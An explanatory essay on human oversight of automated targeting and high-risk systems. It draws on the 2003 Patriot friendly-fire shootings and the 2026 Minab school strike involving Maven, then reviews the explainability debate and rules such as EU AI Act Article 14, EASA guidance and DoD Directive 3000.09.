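According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigation concluded that Patriot misidentified the Tornado because the jet's transponder, the device that answers identification requests, had failed. The cause that investigators emphasise affects the remedy. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure, which would help aircrew but would not help a Patriot crew recognise a false alarm with a different cause.

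In April 2003, Patriot missiles also destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The military found that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database. Agreement among three teams adds little assurance if they all start from the same faulty classification. Between the two shootings, a Patriot battery locked on to a US F-16, according to SpaceNews.

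### A known fault that was missing from training

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes an Army Research Laboratory study of how the shootings came about. US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion. In nine they successfully engaged ballistic missiles, and in two they destroyed friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The figure also leaves out the friendly aircraft that crews tracked and correctly left alone, so it is not the rate at which Patriot misclassified aircraft.

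Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and neither operator training nor battle procedures included information about it. Patriot's organisational culture encouraged crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system "without question". The official inquiries criticised the training for emphasising rote drills over judgement.

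Hawley warns against blaming the crews too much. Over 25 years, Patriot had gradually changed from a system that people operated to one they supervised, and the Army had not changed its training or staffing to match. Designers had left operators with whatever tasks the automation could not handle, without paying much attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them.

The Patriot cases support Miller's argument for doing much of the explaining before the mission. Nobody can study a classifier's weaknesses in one minute, but a crew could remember from training that a friendly jet descending towards its base may look like a missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended training crews on confusing scenarios that included events they had not been briefed about. It is hard to know whether crews with such training would have held their fire. Waiting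 was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

### What reports say about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Much of what the public knows about the US decisions comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources were anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who could share only limited information.

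According to those officials, the site was still classified as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility when it entered the planning software. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that new walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 a US analyst recorded changes to the site in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. The US military therefore had information that could have exposed the error, but apparently not where the target planners would see it.

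The planners used Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines more than 150 data inputs. It cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, and the school site became a recommended target for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with the officials' account that some staff relied too much on AI, because software can work as specified while its users assume it performs a check it was never built to do.

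The officials also described failures outside the software. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on that team reviewed the site. It is unclear whether a review would have led to a warning.

The Patriot crew in Kuwait had a minute because something appeared to be flying towards them. In Minab, the time pressure came from the attack schedule. The school was a fixed building that had been visibly separate from the base for about nine years, but US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If comparing each target with a recent image took ten minutes, 1,000 checks would take 167 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for 20 analysts. Real checks may take longer, but they could begin well before the day of an attack.

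United Nations investigators said in September 2026 that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to conclude the strike was a war crime. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for months, but that officials intended to hold it back until at least after the elections. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. Until it does, the public cannot check how much reliance on Maven contributed to the strike compared with the outdated record, the rushed schedule and the missing review.

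### Why an explanation needs the data's source and date

Suppose planning software recommends a warehouse as a target because a database lists it as an ammunition depot. If the building had become a clinic five years ago and nobody had updated the database, the software would receive the same record and make the same recommendation for the same reasons. Even a perfectly faithful explanation, such as "Listed as ammunition depot, 2 km from the front", would be identical in both cases, so planners could not use it to tell whether the building was a depot or a clinic.

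Adding a date, as in "Based on an image from 2019", helps the planner judge how likely the record is to be out of date, though it doesn't show which case is true, because the date would also be the same in both. If 1% of such buildings change use each year, a one-year-old record has a 1% chance of being wrong for this reason, and an eight-year-old record has a chance of almost 8%. A planner with limited time could check the oldest records first, but even a 1% chance is a strong reason to check a record before a strike that might kill civilians.

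Naming the source gives the planner something to check. "Military database" is too vague, but "satellite image, 4 May 2019" lets the planner compare that image with a newer one. The display should also specify what the date refers to. A database entry might carry last week's date because somebody corrected its coordinates, even though its classification rests on an image from 2019. "Updated last week" would then be true but dangerously misleading. In the convoy experiments, an ambiguous "1 hour" cancelled the benefit of giving a reason.

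A useful message might read: "Ammunition depot. Classified from image of May 2019. Newer image from January 2026, not reviewed." The planner could then open the newer image. Producing this message doesn't require access to the model's reasoning, but the software must keep each fact's source and date when it combines the data.

Software can also make some of the comparisons itself. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies, which is encouraging but does not show how many they miss. Staff who already expected Maven to find stale information may now take the lack of a warning as proof that the record is current. The display could reduce this risk by distinguishing "Compared with January 2026 image,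 no change found" from "No newer image checked".

### Are explanations useful in combat?

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations help the people who design and troubleshoot military AI more than those who use it in combat. Many autonomous weapons follow simple rules and contain little or no AI, so there is no opaque reasoning to explain. Where the AI is opaque, Wood argues, soldiers mainly need to predict when it will and won't work. They can learn this through training and close teamwork with the system, much as soldiers have learned to work with animals. Explanations of a system's reasoning are more useful to engineers who need to find out why it has started doing something unwanted.

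Wood also sees a risk that explainability will become a formality. Commanders might assume that an explainable system is less likely to cause mistakes and put less effort into training people to work with it. This worry is more credible because explanations in some laboratory studies raised trust without improving error detection.

The Patriot cases partly support Wood. People had programmed the system's criteria for classifying missiles, so engineers could in principle read them, but crews lacked a practical understanding of when the classification would fail. The cases also show that Wood's solution depends on the organisation. Soldiers can learn to predict failures only if someone tells them about those failures or lets them practise, and the Army had test results that it never included in training. Wood accepts that knowing why a system makes certain decisions might help soldiers learn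 its limits faster.

Wood's argument also assumes that developers act in good faith and generally set military AI to avoid false targets, even if it misses more real ones. Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles instead made it less likely to miss real threats but more likely to flag false ones. A crew protecting itself may reasonably want a system that misses few threats, but the crew then needs more help to recognise false alarms.

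A person cannot identify which of today's outputs is wrong just by predicting the system's general behaviour. A planner might know exactly how Maven ranks targets and still have no way to spot a school among 1,000 of them. To spot it, the planner needs the reasons and evidence behind the particular recommendation, as Mercado's participants did. Wood acknowledges that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both list explainability as a factor in the responsible use of AI in war.

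The disagreement is smaller if "explanation" includes the source and date of the evidence. Wood makes a good case that a soldier under fire has little use for an account of a neural network's internal reasoning, but that is a much weaker argument against telling a planner that nobody has looked at a building since 2019.

Either kind of information is useless without time to act on it. Witnesses at a congressional human rights hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that AI was shortening the time available to intervene before a strike, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" and that in many cases the person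 who makes the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

This was expert testimony, and it did not measure how often people approve bad targets. But simple arithmetic supports the concern. Twenty analysts who need ten minutes per target can check 120 targets an hour. If software recommends 500 an hour and commanders approve them all at once, most will not get a ten-minute check, however good the explanations are. Commanders can add analysts, check sites in advance or approve fewer targets.

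### What the safety rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in medicine, policing and critical infrastructure. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must enable the people who oversee such a system to:

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies
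- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- disregard or override its output
- stop it safely

Under a 2026 change to the law, these requirements will not apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Medical devices are in the later group, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a brain-controlled arm that went on sale in July 2028 could stay outside these rules for years.

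The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*), so Article 14 would not cover a European army's version of Patriot or Maven.

The clause on automation bias is weaker than it may seem. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it requires developers to enable awareness of the bias but does not directly regulate overreliance. A developer might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, but in one of the experiments on automated advice, telling people to slow down and check did not make their decisions more accurate. The bias also depends on organisational conditions, which the employer controls and the developer may not. A regulator would struggle to prove automation bias in decisions with no clear right answer.

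*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether a company meets Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as "there is a stop button" and "the overseer has received training", or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. The checklist is cheap, but a company could pass it with overseers who detect no wrong outputs. Testing overseers gives direct evidence, but it takes expertise and money, and the results may not carry over from one job to another. Langer and colleagues suggest using the checklist and testing overseers where it leaves doubt.

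Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it sets no test or minimum detection rate. A court or standards body could decide that "effectively" requires evidence of performance. European standards bodies are still working out the details.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The F/A-18 case suggests a weakness in this safeguard, because both people may be looking at the same poor image.

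EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives more detailed guidance on explanations in its concept paper on machine learning, which covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Under its objectives for operational explainability, developers should present explanations clearly and at a time that suits the urgency of the situation. Users should be able to judge from an explanation whether the system's decision is appropriate, and should also see an indication of how reliable the output is. These objectives come closer than Article 14 to requiring explanations that help users detect errors. A developer could hardly show that an explanation does this without testing it with pilots or controllers, but the objectives don't specify how many errors those users must catch.

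US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Interfaces must be readily understandable to trained operators and show the system's status. The directive also requires realistic testing, which could reveal whether operators catch mistakes, but it does not set a minimum detection rate for approval. It mainly concerns weapons, so much of it may not apply to software such as Maven, which recommends targets for people to approve.

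The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021), which does not cover EEG caps, makes non-binding recommendations for laboratory, animal and clinical testing. It also advises developers to consider human factors, which for medical devices usually means watching intended users carry out critical tasks and recording their mistakes. One of those tasks could be noticing that a BCI-controlled arm is reaching for the wrong cup, but the guidance does not specifically require it.

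| Rule | Legal force | What it requires or recommends for operators | Proof that operators detect errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Means to understand limits, interpret outputs, override and stop | "Effective" oversight, but no set test |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance | Clear, timely explanations for judging a decision | Implied by the purpose, with no set detection rate |
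| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | An understandable interface and system status | Realistic testing, with no set detection rate |
| US guidance on implanted brain-computer interfaces | Non-binding advice | A device that its intended users can operate safely | User testing, with no set rate for decoding errors |

The Patriot crew's screen shows why the last column matters. A symbol for an incoming missile is easy to understand, so it could meet a rule that requires only a clear display. A test that included a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would have shown whether crews could tell when the symbol was wrong.

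Such a rule would be hard but possible to meet. If an operator catches 29 out of 29 planted errors, this shows with 95% confidence that the operator would catch at least 90% of errors like them. The result would not cover kinds of error the testers had not thought of. A software update could also make it outdated, and Langer and colleagues leave open how often organisations should repeat such tests.
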